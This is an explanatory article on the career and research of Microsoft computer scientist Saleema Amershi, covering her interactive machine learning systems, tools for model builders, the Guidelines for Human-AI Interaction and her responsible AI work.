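# Saleema Amershi: career and research, from interactive machine learning to AI agents

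## Who is Saleema Amershi, and what posts has she held?

Saleema Amershi is a computer scientist at Microsoft. Her research combines artificial intelligence and human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use computing systems. Microsoft lists her as a Partner Research Manager, a founding member of its AI Frontiers lab and the head of the Magentic team, which builds AI agents and studies how they behave in networks. She previously led a Microsoft team on human-AI interaction and responsible AI, which is work on making AI systems fair, reliable, safe and accountable. She is the first author of the *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), 18 recommendations on how AI systems should behave toward their users.

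### Some terms

In *Human-Centered Machine Learning*, a lecture to students at the University of Washington, Amershi (2016) explained machine learning by starting from ordinary programming. A programmer can write out every step for sorting a list of numbers, but this is much harder for recognizing a digit in an image. The developer instead gives an algorithm many examples, and the algorithm fits a function, called the model, that maps each input to approximately the right answer. Amershi split the practical work into four stages: collecting data, creating features, selecting a model and evaluating it. A feature is a property of the data that the algorithm can use. For a music recommender, her slides listed the genre, the tempo, whether the song has drums, the time of day and whether the listener has heard the song recently.

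In interactive machine learning, a person repeatedly gives a model examples or corrections, sees the result and responds to it. The lecture's example was Crayons, a 2003 system by J. A. Fails and D. R. Olsen, with which a user trains a classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) for the pixels of an image. Crayons generates the features automatically, offers no choice of model and gives up some performance. Amershi said the design accepted these limits so that the system could train quickly and keep the whole job in one program, which lets the user repeat the cycle many times. She thought this suited novices working with data they could understand at a glance, but suited experts less, since they often need their own features or get their labels from outside sources.

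She later came to dislike the term "interactive machine learning". In a February 2018 interview on the Data Stories podcast, *Human-Driven Machine Learning with Saleema Amershi*, she recalled that her early work had defined it as rapid, incremental cycles with a tight coupling between user and system. Since then she had spent years on tools for practitioners, who usually train models in slower batches, and had come to think that most machine learning is interactive to some degree. Even when an algorithm groups unlabeled data by itself, somebody has to set the number of groups, and in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, somebody has to specify the reward. Because "no one ever gets it right the first time", people always have to revise and try again. She worried that a separate label lets people believe that only one part of the field needs to think about users and interfaces.

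That seems right as a complaint about research priorities. As a definition it is very broad, since it includes a data scientist who changes a setting and waits overnight for the result. The narrower sense fits her early papers.

She began working on AI agents much later. An AI agent takes actions, such as browsing the web or sending messages, to reach a goal. It is built on a language model, the kind of model behind chatbots like ChatGPT. In a multi-agent system, several agents work on the same task or interact with one another.

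### From mathematics to HCI

Amershi grew up in Vancouver and enrolled at the University of British Columbia (UBC) to study mathematics. She told Microsoft Research (2020) in a podcast interview that she had wanted to be a mathematics professor and never expected to go into computer science. She had little exposure to computers in high school, but UBC required mathematics majors to take computing courses. She enjoyed computing, which she described as "putting math to work". She earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and mathematics and a master's in computer science at UBC.

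While there she joined the Laboratory for Computational Intelligence and worked on intelligent tutoring systems, programs that adapt their teaching to the individual student. By her account, the rest of her career followed from a series of annoyances. A tutoring system of that period relied on a "giant belief network", a large web of linked probabilities that experts tuned by hand for that one system. This was powerful but did not scale, so she turned to machine learning to avoid the hand-tuning. She then found the machine learning tools frustrating, because it was hard to collect and clean data and to work out why a model had gone wrong. She wanted better tools for herself, which led her into interactive machine learning and HCI. Finally, as an ordinary user, she was annoyed that she could not steer the recommender systems and social networks she used every day, and she wanted to give people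 controls for them.

Amershi's account of her career, including her move away from hand-tuning, fits fairly well with the *Saleema Amershi* page on dblp, an online bibliography of computer science. She published five papers from her UBC work between 2005 and 2008, all with Cristina Conati and some also with Giuseppe Carenini, Alan Mackworth and David Poole. In 2006 she and Conati wrote about recognizing groups of learners automatically. In 2007 they wrote about using both supervised and unsupervised machine learning (with and without labeled examples) to model students. Another 2007 paper, with Conati as first author, used eye-tracking data for user modeling.

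Her interest in HCI looks older than her story suggests, though. Her first listed paper, from 2005, is about CIspace, a learning environment that teaches AI through interactive pictures of algorithms. That paper and a longer journal article on CIspace from 2008 both have "usability" in their titles. She was thinking about usability before she had machine learning tools to be frustrated with, or at least before she published on them.

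### Washington and the internships

Amershi earned her PhD in computer science and engineering at the University of Washington in Seattle. Her early work there included CoSearch, a system she built with Meredith Ringel Morris for people searching the web together in the same place, and research with Daniel Weld, James Fogarty and others on extracting information from Wikipedia. She also published papers on entering text with several mice on one shared display and on ways of using the web in developing regions. In 2009, with Fogarty, Ashish Kapoor and Desney Tan, she published her first paper on interactive machine learning by end users, people who use a system without being experts in how it is built. Within two years this had become her main subject, and she finished her PhD in 2012 with a dissertation titled *Designing for Effective End-User Interaction with Machine Learning*. In 2011 she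 also helped edit the proceedings of CHI, a leading HCI conference, which met that year in Vancouver.

Amershi did three internships at Microsoft Research, across the lake in Redmond, and kept collaborating with its researchers between them. When she took a permanent job there, people asked whether she was back for another internship.

Amershi joined Microsoft Research in late 2012 or early 2013, judging by her 2012 dissertation and two later statements. In February 2018 she told Data Stories that she had been there for a little over five years, and in February 2020 she told Microsoft Research that she had joined about seven years earlier.

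She joined the machine learning group as its first hire from HCI. In the 2020 interview she remembered having to explain what she brought to machine learning "and why I was even there", and said her colleagues took a while to see how her skills complemented theirs. She thought people had since become more open to this.

### Groups and titles at Microsoft

Amershi belonged to the Machine Teaching Group when she gave the Washington lecture on March 1, 2016. Machine teaching research aims to help people teach a learning system well, rather than to improve the learning algorithm. In her slides, she used the example of a classroom, where students can learn better by taking notes, practicing or using mnemonics, and treated teaching as a separate subject alongside learning.

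In the 2018 interview, she said she worked on tools for the practitioners and data scientists who build machine learning systems, and on interfaces for people who use them as recommenders and intelligent assistants. By 2020 she was a principal researcher in the Adaptive Systems and Interaction group and was also working on responsible AI. She told Microsoft Research that this work was now what motivated her, and called it "both exciting and terrifying". She also chaired a working group of Aether, Microsoft's internal advisory committee on responsible AI.

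By September 2022, according to a conference biography on Researchr, Amershi was a Senior Principal Research Manager and led the Human-AI eXperiences (HAX) team, which built tools for creating responsible AI products. She was still chairing the Aether group.

AI Frontiers was founded within Microsoft Research a year later, in October 2023, according to an earlier version of the lab's *AI Frontiers* page. John Langford, a machine learning researcher and one of the organizers, recalled in *The End of AI Frontiers* (2026) that after the release of ChatGPT, it seemed clear that a single researcher with a clever idea could no longer move fast enough against well-supported groups elsewhere. Several colleagues agreed, and they set up a lab to organize larger joint efforts. Ece Kamar headed the lab, which had about 50 people. Microsoft Research described its purpose as pushing the frontier of AI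 "capability, efficiency and control".

Amershi's team kept the name HAX (Human-AI eXperiences) when it moved to the AI Frontiers lab. Microsoft Research's *HAX team* page places the group in that lab, and by then its interests included AI agents, multi-agent systems, responsible AI and interactive machine learning. The team later took the name Magentic, though Microsoft's pages on the team do not date the change. The name had first appeared on Magentic-One, software that the group described in a November 2024 paper. The team's members stayed much the same. Microsoft's *The Human-AI eXperiences (HAX) Team* page lists Adam Fourney, Victor Dibia, Gagan Bansal and Hussein Mozannar under Amershi, and all four co-wrote the Magentic-One paper.

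Her promotion to Partner is also hard to date. A Microsoft project page that already lists Kamar as head of AI Frontiers still lists Amershi as a Senior Principal Research Manager, which suggests that she was promoted after October 2023. The HAX team page lists her as a Partner, so the promotion probably came before the team changed its name, though her title on that page could have been updated later.

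On September 14, 2026, Microsoft Research announced on its *AI Frontiers* page that the lab was now part of Microsoft AI, a separate and much larger division, and would pursue the same goals there. Langford disagreed and left the company. He thinks the leaders of Microsoft AI believe in making models bigger, "and aggressively not research". He added that every other founding member of the lab's leadership team "seems to have come to a similar conclusion".

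Langford names nobody in that remark, and there is no good reason to assume he meant Amershi. Microsoft describes her as a founding member of the lab, which is not obviously the same as belonging to its founding leadership team. It still listed her as head of the Magentic team in November 2026. EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026) also noted that when Langford announced that AI Frontiers is "over", he may have meant either the original group he helped to organize or the whole lab. The lab's page still named Kamar as its director.

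### Recurring collaborators

Amershi's position in author lists has changed along with her job titles. As a student, she was usually the first author. Her most recent first-author entry on dblp, whose list runs to December 2025, is a talk from 2020 that she wrote alone. Since then she has mostly been listed last, the position often used for the senior researcher in computing papers. Much of her recent work is therefore by teams she leads.

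Daniel Weld has worked with Amershi over a longer period than anyone else on the list, from 2008 to 2024. After the Wikipedia projects of 2008 and 2009, Weld worked with her and Fogarty on ReGroup, a 2012 system that helps people create groups of contacts in a social network. Weld also co-wrote the *Guidelines* and a 2024 paper on how people and agents communicate. Fogarty co-wrote more of the doctoral work, with six papers, but does not appear on the list after 2012.

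Bongshin Lee and Jina Suh worked with Amershi mainly during her years of building tools. Lee first appears as a co-author in 2011, on a system that helped network operators sort alarms, and later worked with Amershi on visual tools for examining a model's errors. Suh and Amershi worked together on a 2014 system for non-experts to build models, and on several of the visual tools from 2015 on. They also wrote together about machine teaching and about how many labels a classifier needs when a person and an algorithm both choose examples. Suh is also an author of the *Guidelines*.

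Amershi began writing papers with Ece Kamar well before Kamar ran the lab. Their first joint paper, from 2017, used crowd workers to label data and reveal its ambiguities. Its first author, Joseph Chang, was an intern from Carnegie Mellon, so by then Amershi was working with interns of her own. She and Kamar later worked together on a 2019 study of software engineering for machine learning, a 2023 paper on generating training text with language models and, from 2024, papers on agents.

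Amershi's work on agents has a core group of co-authors. Adam Fourney, who had already worked on the *Guidelines* and on a 2021 tool for anticipating the failures of language systems, is an author of all seven papers that dblp lists for Amershi in 2024 and 2025. Microsoft Research's *News & features* page also lists a post by the two about making agents and their tools compatible. Gagan Bansal is an author of six of the seven papers and first appeared with Amershi in 2019, as a co-organizer of a workshop on human-centered machine learning. On a personal website, *Gagan Bansal*, Bansal claims a share in creating AutoGen, the team's widely used software for building multi-agent systems. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, is a less frequent co-author. He worked on the *Guidelines*, the 2024 paper about communication with agents, and two 2025 papers, one about markets in which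 agents trade and one about how well agents collaborate.

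## What did her early research show about people training machines?

When Amershi began her doctoral work, several research systems already let non-experts train a model for one job. Amershi (2012) wrote in *Designing for Effective End-User Interaction with Machine Learning* that researchers still lacked a general understanding of how to design the interaction between the person and the system. Her dissertation, advised by James Fogarty, examined this question through three systems: CueFlik for sorting images, CueT for sorting network alarms, and ReGroup for creating groups of friends.

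An algorithm often learns most from labels on the examples it is least certain about. A technique called active learning finds those examples and asks the person to label them. But answering a stream of such questions is tedious, and Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2011), in *Effective End-User Interaction with Machine Learning*, warned against treating the user as a "passive information oracle". Complete freedom to choose examples can be just as frustrating if the user picks ones that teach the system very little.

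### CueFlik

*CueFlik* (Fogarty, Tan and colleagues, 2008), which Amershi did not co-author, introduced a program of the same name that reorders web image search results. In the paper's example, a user searches for "mountain" and wants only scenery, but the top results include a movie poster and a picture of a dog. The user drags several scenic photos into a panel to start a rule called "scenic", and CueFlik ranks all the images by that rule. The user then marks more images as matching or not matching, and repeats this until the ranking looks right. The finished rule also works on other searches, such as "water" or "scenic", which brings up several photos of a car called the Renault Scénic.

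CueFlik has no concept of a mountain. It compares images by their color, brightness, edges, overall shape and texture, and it learns how much weight to give each of these. It chooses weights that bring images with the same label close together and push the two classes apart. If the matching images are all mostly yellow, the rejected ones are not, and the matching images have nothing else in common, hue gets most of the weight. Every image then gets a score:

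score = 1 − P / (P + N)

Here P is the image's distance to the nearest matching example, and N is its distance to the nearest rejected one. A photo at distance 1 from the nearest scenic example and 3 from the nearest rejected one scores 0.75, while a photo equally far from both scores 0.5.

In the first experiment, Fogarty and colleagues had 12 people try six versions of the interface. People made better rules, from fewer examples and in less time, when they saw only the 50 best and 50 worst matches than when they saw the whole ranking. Adding images chosen by active learning did not improve the rules. The whole ranking may have led to worse rules because it showed people the unclear matches in the middle, where they kept correcting small errors and may have taught the system irrelevant details.

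Amershi's part in this work began with *Overview-Based Example Selection in End-User Interactive Concept Learning* (Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues, 2009), which replaced the best and worst matches with "overviews". The best and worst matches are easy to judge, but they closely resemble images the user has already labeled, so labeling more of them adds little information. For an overview, the software picked images one at a time, each unlike those already picked but typical of those still left. One version did this over the whole space of images, and another lined images up along the main ways they varied. Each version came with or without "neighbors", similar images next to each pick that were meant to show what they had in common.

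Twenty people used these four interfaces and the older best-and-worst one, training two concepts with each. For each task, they received ten target images on paper, such as product photos, and had up to four minutes to train CueFlik on about 1,000 search results. The researchers hid the targets from the results and measured the targets' average rank under the finished concept, so a lower number was better. The overviews produced better concepts, with an average rank of 178 against 223. People took longer with the overviews, 197 seconds against 176, and their opinions of the interfaces in the questionnaires did not differ significantly.

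The logs also showed that people did not know when to stop. With the overviews, they came close to their best result after 108 seconds, when the targets had an average rank of 128. They then continued for another 89 seconds and made the concept worse. With the older interface, the average rank similarly worsened from 149 to 223. Including neighbors in the overviews also hurt the results, with a final average rank of 197, compared with 159 without them. Participants complained that too many of the images were near duplicates.

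People who train a model past its best version need a way to return to it. In *Examining Multiple Potential Models in End-User Interactive Concept Learning*, Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2010) let participants undo steps, remove labels and go back to earlier models. This improved the final models for difficult concepts. According to the 2011 summary by Amershi and colleagues, people used these options in 68% of the tasks that offered them and needed no extra time overall. One participant said working without them felt like typing without a backspace key.

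The same study tested a history display that plotted an estimate of each model's reliability. The software calculated the estimate by leaving out one labeled image at a time, training on the rest and checking the prediction, a method machine learning researchers use routinely. With the plot on screen, people spent more time and took more actions but did not get better models. Some seem to have tried to raise the line instead of looking at the images. The estimate came only from images the user had already labeled, so the line could rise without the model ranking the other images any better.

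### CueT

CueT dealt with a stream of data whose categories kept changing, whereas a CueFlik user has one fixed idea in mind and a fixed set of images. Amershi, Lee and colleagues (2011) explained in *CueT* that a large computer network produces thousands of alarms a day about problems such as failed fans and overloaded links, and that a single fault can set off many of them. Operators group related alarms into "tickets" for engineers to investigate. The researchers watched two operators work for an hour each. The operators largely ignored the output of the center's automatic rules, which were hard to keep up to date.

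When an operator clicks on an alarm, CueT compares it with the alarms in each open ticket on 17 measures, covering details such as device name and event type. It lists the closest tickets and explains each recommendation by showing the most similar alarm in that ticket. A plot of the distances lets the operator see whether one ticket stands out or several fit about equally well. If no ticket is close enough, CueT recommends opening a new one. The operator then drags the alarm to a ticket, and this decision becomes training data.

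In the version the team tested, CueT adjusted the weights of its 17 measures only during the first 30 alarms and then kept them fixed. After that, it adapted as the set of tickets changed and by recalculating its cut-off for opening a new ticket from the five most recent times an operator had opened one.

Eleven members of the network operations team sorted 80 alarms with CueT and 80 with a replica of their usual software. None was then a frontline operator, but six considered themselves experts at the job. The researchers merged the usual software's two windows into one for the replica, which made the comparison fairer. Alarms stayed on screen for an average of 108 seconds before someone dealt with them using CueT, compared with 278 seconds using the replica. All 11 participants preferred CueT.

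CueT did not improve accuracy, which was 71.8% with it and 76.4% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The data included a special type of alarm for which operators normally have orders to open a new ticket every time, however similar it looks to an existing one. Once the researchers excluded 39 of these alarms, accuracy was higher with CueT, at 81.3% against 72.4%.

Excluding the special alarms is a reasonable way to test the system on the cases it was meant for. But real operators handle those alarms too, and their managers issued special instructions of this kind daily. Amershi and colleagues reported better accuracy in their abstract without mentioning the exclusion. The evidence for faster handling is stronger, because that result held with and without the special alarms.

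### ReGroup and the design space

Amershi, Fogarty and Weld (2012) took the same approach in *ReGroup*, to help people create a group of friends when they had something to share. They hoped this would also encourage better privacy habits. As the user adds people, ReGroup learns a probabilistic model of who belongs in that group. It then suggests more members and characteristics for filtering the list of friends. For instance, someone who starts with a few former colleagues might see other likely colleagues near the top and a filter for their shared workplace.

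In the evaluation, ReGroup helped people create large and varied groups. Searching by name or picking from an alphabetical list worked better for small groups whose members the user could easily remember. This is to be expected, since typing a few names is faster than teaching a system whom to include, but it means that interactive machine learning is only worthwhile when the task is big enough.

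The dissertation's fourth contribution was a "design space" describing the goals and constraints that shape this kind of interaction. Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014) summarized it in *Power to the People*. It covers factors a designer has to work with, such as how long people will use the model, what they are paying attention to while they train it, and what data it learns from. It also covers what the designer can vary: what feedback the model gives and how visible it is, how finely the user can control it, when it takes input, and how long it keeps that input.

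The three systems differ on most of these points. A CueFlik user deliberately builds a rule and may keep it for later searches, while a network operator trains CueT only as a by-product of clearing a queue of alarms. CueT also has to stop using old tickets, whereas a CueFlik user may want every example to count. The design space helps a designer notice such differences, but it does not determine the right choice for each case. The 2014 article listed general principles for designing these systems as future work, and Amershi later took up a broader version of that task in the *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*.

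### The argument of "Power to the People"

Amershi wrote *Power to the People* with Maya Cakmak, W. Bradley Knox and Todd Kulesza, and all four contributed equally. They argued that researchers cannot understand an interactive learning system by studying the algorithm alone. The system updates after each input and users react to each update, so the final model depends on both the users and the algorithm.

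In one of their case studies, people taught a simulated robot frog to reach water by rewarding its behavior. Many such systems assume that rewards measure how good an action was. Knox and Peter Stone found that people give more praise than criticism, and that this can lead the frog to avoid the water. Reaching the water ends both the task and the rewards, so a system that maximizes its total reward over time can do better by never finishing. Earlier researchers had avoided the problem with systems that pursued only immediate reward. Once Knox and Stone understood the cause, they designed an algorithm that could learn from long-term human reward, and it handled unfamiliar situations better.

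Another case involved Wekinator, a program that Rebecca Fiebrink and colleagues had built so that musicians could train a computer to respond to their gestures. While trying to train it to recognize bowing movements, a professional cellist discovered that her bowing was less precise than she had believed. An experiment with a fixed set of labeled recordings could not have shown this effect on the user, because the person who supplies the labels never gets to react to the results.

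The cases make a good argument for user studies. The article also claims that nobody can separate the contributions of the user and the system, which is a bit too strong. Amershi's CueFlik experiments kept the learning algorithm the same and changed which images people saw, which isolated the effect of the display quite well. Such an experiment cannot show whether the same display would help with a different algorithm, and Amershi and colleagues warned against generalizing too far from one combination. They also cautioned that more control and transparency do not always help, which fits the failure of CueFlik's reliability plot.

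### Tools for people who build models

At Microsoft, Amershi turned increasingly to the people who build models for a living, who also have trouble with labels. In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, a 2014 paper with Kulesza as first author, she and her colleagues studied "concept evolution", their term for how people's idea of a category shifts as they label. Someone sorting web pages into "travel" and "not travel" may reject the first airport parking page and accept the fifth without going back to change the first. The team let people put similar items into groups, tag the groups and decide or change their minds about a whole group later. In her slides for the University of Washington lecture, Amershi said that grouping and tagging make these decisions visible. Across five experiments, the researchers found that concept evolution was a real problem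 and that people labeled more consistently with the structured method.

Amershi and five colleagues presented ModelTracker in a 2015 paper of that name. It was for the next stage, when a model exists and makes mistakes. Practitioners usually judged a model by summary figures such as overall accuracy, which show how often it is wrong but not why. To find out why, they had to stop building, open another tool and look through individual errors. The team thought this interruption discouraged people from examining the errors at all.

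ModelTracker puts both kinds of information in one picture. Each labeled example is a small box whose position shows the model's score and whose color shows the correct label. In a spam filter, for example, most legitimate emails would sit at one end and most spam at the other. An email labeled legitimate at the far spam end is a confident mistake, and clicking on its box opens the email. The practitioner might find that somebody labeled it wrongly, or that it differs from spam in a way the model's features don't capture. These problems need different fixes, but the accuracy figure would be the same in either case.

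Practitioners at Microsoft used ModelTracker on real models over six months, and the logs showed that they opened it often and at every stage of the work. In a controlled experiment on finding and fixing errors, participants preferred ModelTracker to traditional tools, but their models were about equally good with either. Six months of real use is unusual for this kind of research, and it is better evidence of the tool's value than a preference expressed after one session.

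*Machine Teaching*, a 2017 paper led by Patrice Simard and co-authored by Amershi, is a proposal rather than an experiment. It argues that demand for machine learning had outgrown the supply of experts, so the field should make teaching a model easy enough for many more people. Simard and colleagues wanted machine teaching to borrow methods from software engineering, such as breaking a problem into parts.

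People can now use language models to do much of this work without training a new model. Someone who wants the scenic photos from a set can ask for them in ordinary words, perhaps with an example or two, and a general model will usually find them. CueFlik's method of weighing color against texture is therefore mostly of historical interest. But the user still has to judge the results, and someone whose idea of "scenic" changes partway through can write inconsistent instructions as easily as inconsistent labels.

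By 2019 Amershi was studying whole teams. *Software Engineering for Machine Learning*, with Amershi as first author and Ece Kamar as a co-author, is a case study of how Microsoft's software teams built AI features. The researchers interviewed 14 people and then surveyed 551. They used the results to describe a nine-stage workflow, from deciding what the model should do, through collecting, cleaning and labeling data, to monitoring the model once customers are using it. Teams often had to return from a late stage to an early one.

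They identified three main ways in which this work differed from ordinary software development. Finding, managing and keeping track of versions of data was much harder than doing the same for code. Adapting or reusing a model took skills that software teams often lacked. Models were also hard to keep separate. Engineers normally divide a program into modules so that one team can change its part without disturbing the others. But if one model's output feeds into another, improving the first can make the second worse, because the second has learned to work with the old errors.

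These findings came from employees' reports about their own work at a single company with far more resources than most. They also predate the practice of building products on somebody else's language model, so the balance between the nine stages has probably changed for many teams. Newcomers worried more than veterans about training and education, but the survey's clearest result was that collecting, cleaning and managing data ranked as the top challenge at every level of experience. Amershi had made the same complaint about her own student projects.

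## What has she done for responsible AI at Microsoft?

Amershi's best-known work is about what happens after a team releases its model to users. Designers had long tried to make software behave consistently so that people know what to expect, but AI features often can't. A phone keyboard may suggest different words after an update, and a search engine may show two people different results for the same query. In her 2020 interview with Microsoft Research, Amershi said that product teams were struggling with such features while twenty years of useful research went largely unused. The advice was scattered across research fields and companies, and much of it was hard to apply. A recommendation might have been tried only on a chatbot, or it might be to make a system trustworthy, with no explanation of how to do that.

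### The Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condensed this advice into a single short list. The paper has 13 authors and received an honorable mention at CHI. The team started with 168 recommendations from AI products, companies' own guidelines, articles for the public and research papers. Three of them sorted these into 35 concepts. The team then dropped the concepts that were too vague ("build trust"), applied to only one kind of product or had nothing specific to do with AI, which left 20.

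Next, 11 team members inspected 13 AI products and features, looking for places where each one followed or broke the guidelines. They merged guidelines that overlapped, split one that covered three different things, and dropped those that nobody could observe in an interface. For example, they dropped "be especially conservative in the beginning", which matters to the people who build the model but which a designer can't check. Eighteen guidelines remained, eight of which correspond to principles that co-author Eric Horvitz had published in 1999.

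The team grouped the guidelines by when they matter to the user. Two apply initially. One of these, "Make clear how well the system can do what it can do", means designers should show how often the system may be wrong. Microsoft's example is a fitness tracker that misses steps on stairs and counts extra ones when its wearer sits on a swing. Four apply during interaction, including choosing a good time to interrupt and avoiding social biases.

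Five more apply when the system is wrong. "Support efficient invocation" means making an AI feature easy to call up when it doesn't act as the user wants, and "Support efficient dismissal" means making it easy to ignore when it appears unwanted. "Scope services when in doubt" means the system should do less when it is uncertain. For instance, Microsoft Word may offer several corrections instead of choosing one. The last seven guidelines apply over time, as the system learns and changes. They include "Update and adapt cautiously" and "Provide global controls", which means letting people decide what the system monitors and how it behaves.

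In the main test, 49 people who worked in or studied HCI each examined an AI feature in a product they already knew. They covered 20 popular products, two of which were Microsoft's. After removing duplicates and misunderstandings, the team had 785 judgments. Participants judged that the product followed the guideline in 313 cases, broke it in 277, and fell in between in 89. In the other 106, they thought the guideline did not apply.

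Participants found nearly every guideline applied in every product category. The exceptions were "Scope services when in doubt" for social networks and "Update and adapt cautiously" for activity trackers, both of which are hard to observe in one session. Products often failed to explain their behavior, despite the research on explanations. One participant looking at shopping recommendations wrote, "I have no idea why this is being shown to me."

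The guideline on social bias caused more disagreement. One participant thought that a navigation app could not be biased unless its users were "biased against fastest route". Another pointed out that such an app was built on the assumption that everyone walks at a healthy person's speed. One person saw no bias in a voice assistant, while another objected that its default voice was female, like a stereotypical secretary. Amershi and colleagues concluded that a varied group of evaluators may be necessary. A small team of similar people could check a product against this guideline in good faith and miss most of the problems.

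After the study, the team reworded nine guidelines and asked 11 experts to compare the old and new versions. The experts preferred the new wording for eight of the nine, but five experts still found it hard to distinguish the guideline about what a system can do from the one about how well it can do it.

### Do the guidelines help users?

The 49-person study showed that practitioners could understand the guidelines and recognize them in real products, but not that following them helps anyone. Participants could have found the same 313 examples even if users cared about none of them.

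In *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys* (2023), Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, with Amershi as the last of four authors, asked ordinary users instead. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and ran a separate survey for each guideline. Each participant read about two fictional products, Kelso and Ione, which were identical except that one followed the guideline and the other broke it. In the survey on timing, for example, one email program held back notifications while the user was busy and the other showed them as messages arrived. Participants rated each product and then chose between them.

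Sixteen of the 18 surveys worked. In these, 904 of 1,043 people (87%) chose the product that followed the guideline. The share ranged from 61% to 98% across the surveys, though Li and colleagues warned against using these figures to compare the guidelines because the surveys described different products. The lowest share was for a document editor that defined acronyms according to the user's workplace. Some people preferred a standard dictionary because they worried about privacy or wanted to see all the possible definitions.

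One of the two failed surveys tested the guideline about how well a system works. It compared two products that differed only in that one offered slide designs "you might like" and the other offered designs "you will like". Of the 60 people who passed the attention check, 22 could not tell the products apart. Another 20 noticed the changed word but did not take it as a sign of how well the product might perform. In the 2019 study, a practitioner had given almost the same phrase, "we think you'll like", as a clear example of following this guideline. Designers may think this kind of wording warns people about errors when most users don't read it that way.

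Choosing between two written descriptions is also quite different from using a product. People who see the descriptions side by side can easily tell which product has the extra feature and pick that one. In the survey on making clear what a system can do, 86% preferred the product that followed the guideline, but their ratings of the two products did not differ significantly on any measure, including trust and usefulness. Li and colleagues wanted to know how each guideline affects people's impressions, not whether the guidelines work, which they thought earlier research had already established.

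In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) had people use a mock email program that highlighted meeting requests and offered to add them to the calendar. The researchers designed it to be right only half the time, although people expected about 75%. In 20 emails, one version raised eight false alarms and missed two requests, while the other raised two false alarms and missed eight.

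People rated the version with more false alarms as more accurate, by 13 percentage points, and were more willing to use it, likely because a user can ignore a wrong highlight but has to enter a missed meeting by hand. The researchers had predicted that people would prefer fewer false alarms, which is what many practitioners believed.

The same experiment tested ways of preparing people for an imperfect system, as the first two guidelines recommend. Some participants saw a gauge showing 50% accuracy, some saw examples of how the program judged different sentences, and some got a slider to make it highlight more or less often. For the two versions combined, this preparation made no significant difference to acceptance, but it increased acceptance and satisfaction among people using the version that missed more requests.

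This is more direct evidence than the surveys provide, and it suggests that setting expectations can help. But the task took about ten minutes, and the researchers looked at the two versions separately after finding no overall effect, so somebody should repeat the experiment before designers rely on it much. The experiment also leaves most of the 18 guidelines untested.

Practitioners have a different complaint about this kind of guidance. For *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines*, Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues (2023) interviewed 31 people who had used Google's People + AI Guidebook, which is longer than Microsoft's list but has similar aims. The interviewees found it useful for improving a design, teaching colleagues and winning arguments about what to build, but much less useful for deciding what AI should do in the first place. One product manager described a team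 that was trying to predict when a search had loaded all its results, although users only cared about the first three.

The interviewees also wanted examples from their own fields, such as medical imaging, and ways to measure whether the guidance had improved their products. All of them had chosen to use the guidebook and about half worked at Google, so they were probably keener on such guidance than most designers. Their complaint about choosing the right problem seems to apply even more to Microsoft's Guidelines. Google's guidebook has a chapter on users' needs, whereas Amershi and colleagues deliberately limited the Guidelines to what a designer can see in an interface.

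### Planning to fail

In the 2020 interview, Amershi argued more broadly that responsible AI requires "planning to fail". A model simplifies the world, so it will get some cases wrong however carefully a team builds and tests it. Designers should therefore list the likely errors in advance and give people ways to notice and override them.

Her example was a system that unlocks an account by recognizing the owner's face. It can mistakenly let a stranger in (a false positive) or shut the owner out (a false negative). Such a system typically scores how well a face matches and accepts any score above a threshold. A higher threshold keeps out more strangers but also rejects the owner more often. Amershi considered false positives much worse in this case, which is a reason to set the threshold high. The owner then needs a way in that does not depend on face recognition.

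With the email program, misses seemed worse for users than false alarms. A team therefore has to know how each kind of error affects users before it can choose a good balance. Amershi wanted user researchers and designers to take part from the start, so that people's needs would determine even the choice of algorithm. She thought companies often built the technology first and added an interface later.

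Her list of failures included users' mistaken expectations as well as the model's own errors. For example, a doctor who thinks a system is smarter than it is may rely on it too much and harm a patient. She did not think more documentation would solve this, because "nobody reads documentation". She preferred to show people examples of what a system can do and to give them controls, much as the email experiment had done.

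All of this works best when the person harmed by an error can see it. The owner of a locked account notices immediately, but a job applicant wrongly ranked low by a hiring system will probably never find out. The recruiter who could overrule the system has little reason to check. Amershi did say that teams should think about everyone a system affects. She also discussed hiring systems biased against women, mainly to answer people who defend the results as "just reality" or "just math". She replied that no model can include everything that makes someone a good employee, so its output is not simply reality. This is a good reply, but the applicant still needs a way to discover and challenge the mistake.

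Amershi used the word "failures" deliberately. She thought the usual words, "issues" and "problems", made them a lower priority, whereas a failure is "a showstopper". This fits awkwardly with her main argument, because if every AI system sometimes fails, a failure can't always be a reason to hold back a product. She presumably meant that a team should deal with the failures it can foresee before releasing a system. She also advised teams to set aside resources for this work early, so that they could not later say they had run out of time or money.

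### Aether, HAX and the Responsible AI Standard

Amershi says the Guidelines came out of the Aether committee's working group on human-AI interaction and collaboration. She co-chaired the group in 2019, according to Microsoft Research's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design*, and later became its chair. Horvitz and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, founded the committee in 2016, according to *Aether Committee*, a history on Horvitz's website. Aether stands for "AI and ethics in engineering and research".

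In its current profile of Amershi, Microsoft lists her as a member of its advisory "Committee on AI, Engineering, and Ethics". This is very probably Aether, since the names and advisory roles are so similar, but Microsoft does not call it that in the profile.

As head of the HAX team, Amershi also worked on making the Guidelines easier to apply. Microsoft Research had warned that they were not a simple checklist, and that designers would sometimes have to weigh one against another. The HAX Toolkit combines the Guidelines with a workbook for planning which ones to apply and how, design patterns for solving common problems, and a "playbook" that generates test scenarios from the ways a system is likely to fail. On its *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* page, Microsoft tells product teams to go through the workbook together. People outside the company can learn about the Guidelines from *Use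 guidelines for human-AI interaction*, part of Microsoft's public online training.

According to Amershi's profile, the Guidelines and the toolkit also "helped shape" Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rules for building AI systems. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI wrote the Standard with help from Aether experts. The public version (Microsoft, 2022) gives the claim some support. It recommends the Guidelines in three places: for keeping systems under human control, for making them understandable to people who use them to make decisions, and for managing failures.

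These are recommendations, though, and the Standard lists them separately from its requirements, so a team could meet the requirements without reading the Guidelines. The Standard does not name the HAX Toolkit, although it does name some other tools, such as Fairlearn, which helps developers check whether a system treats groups of people differently.

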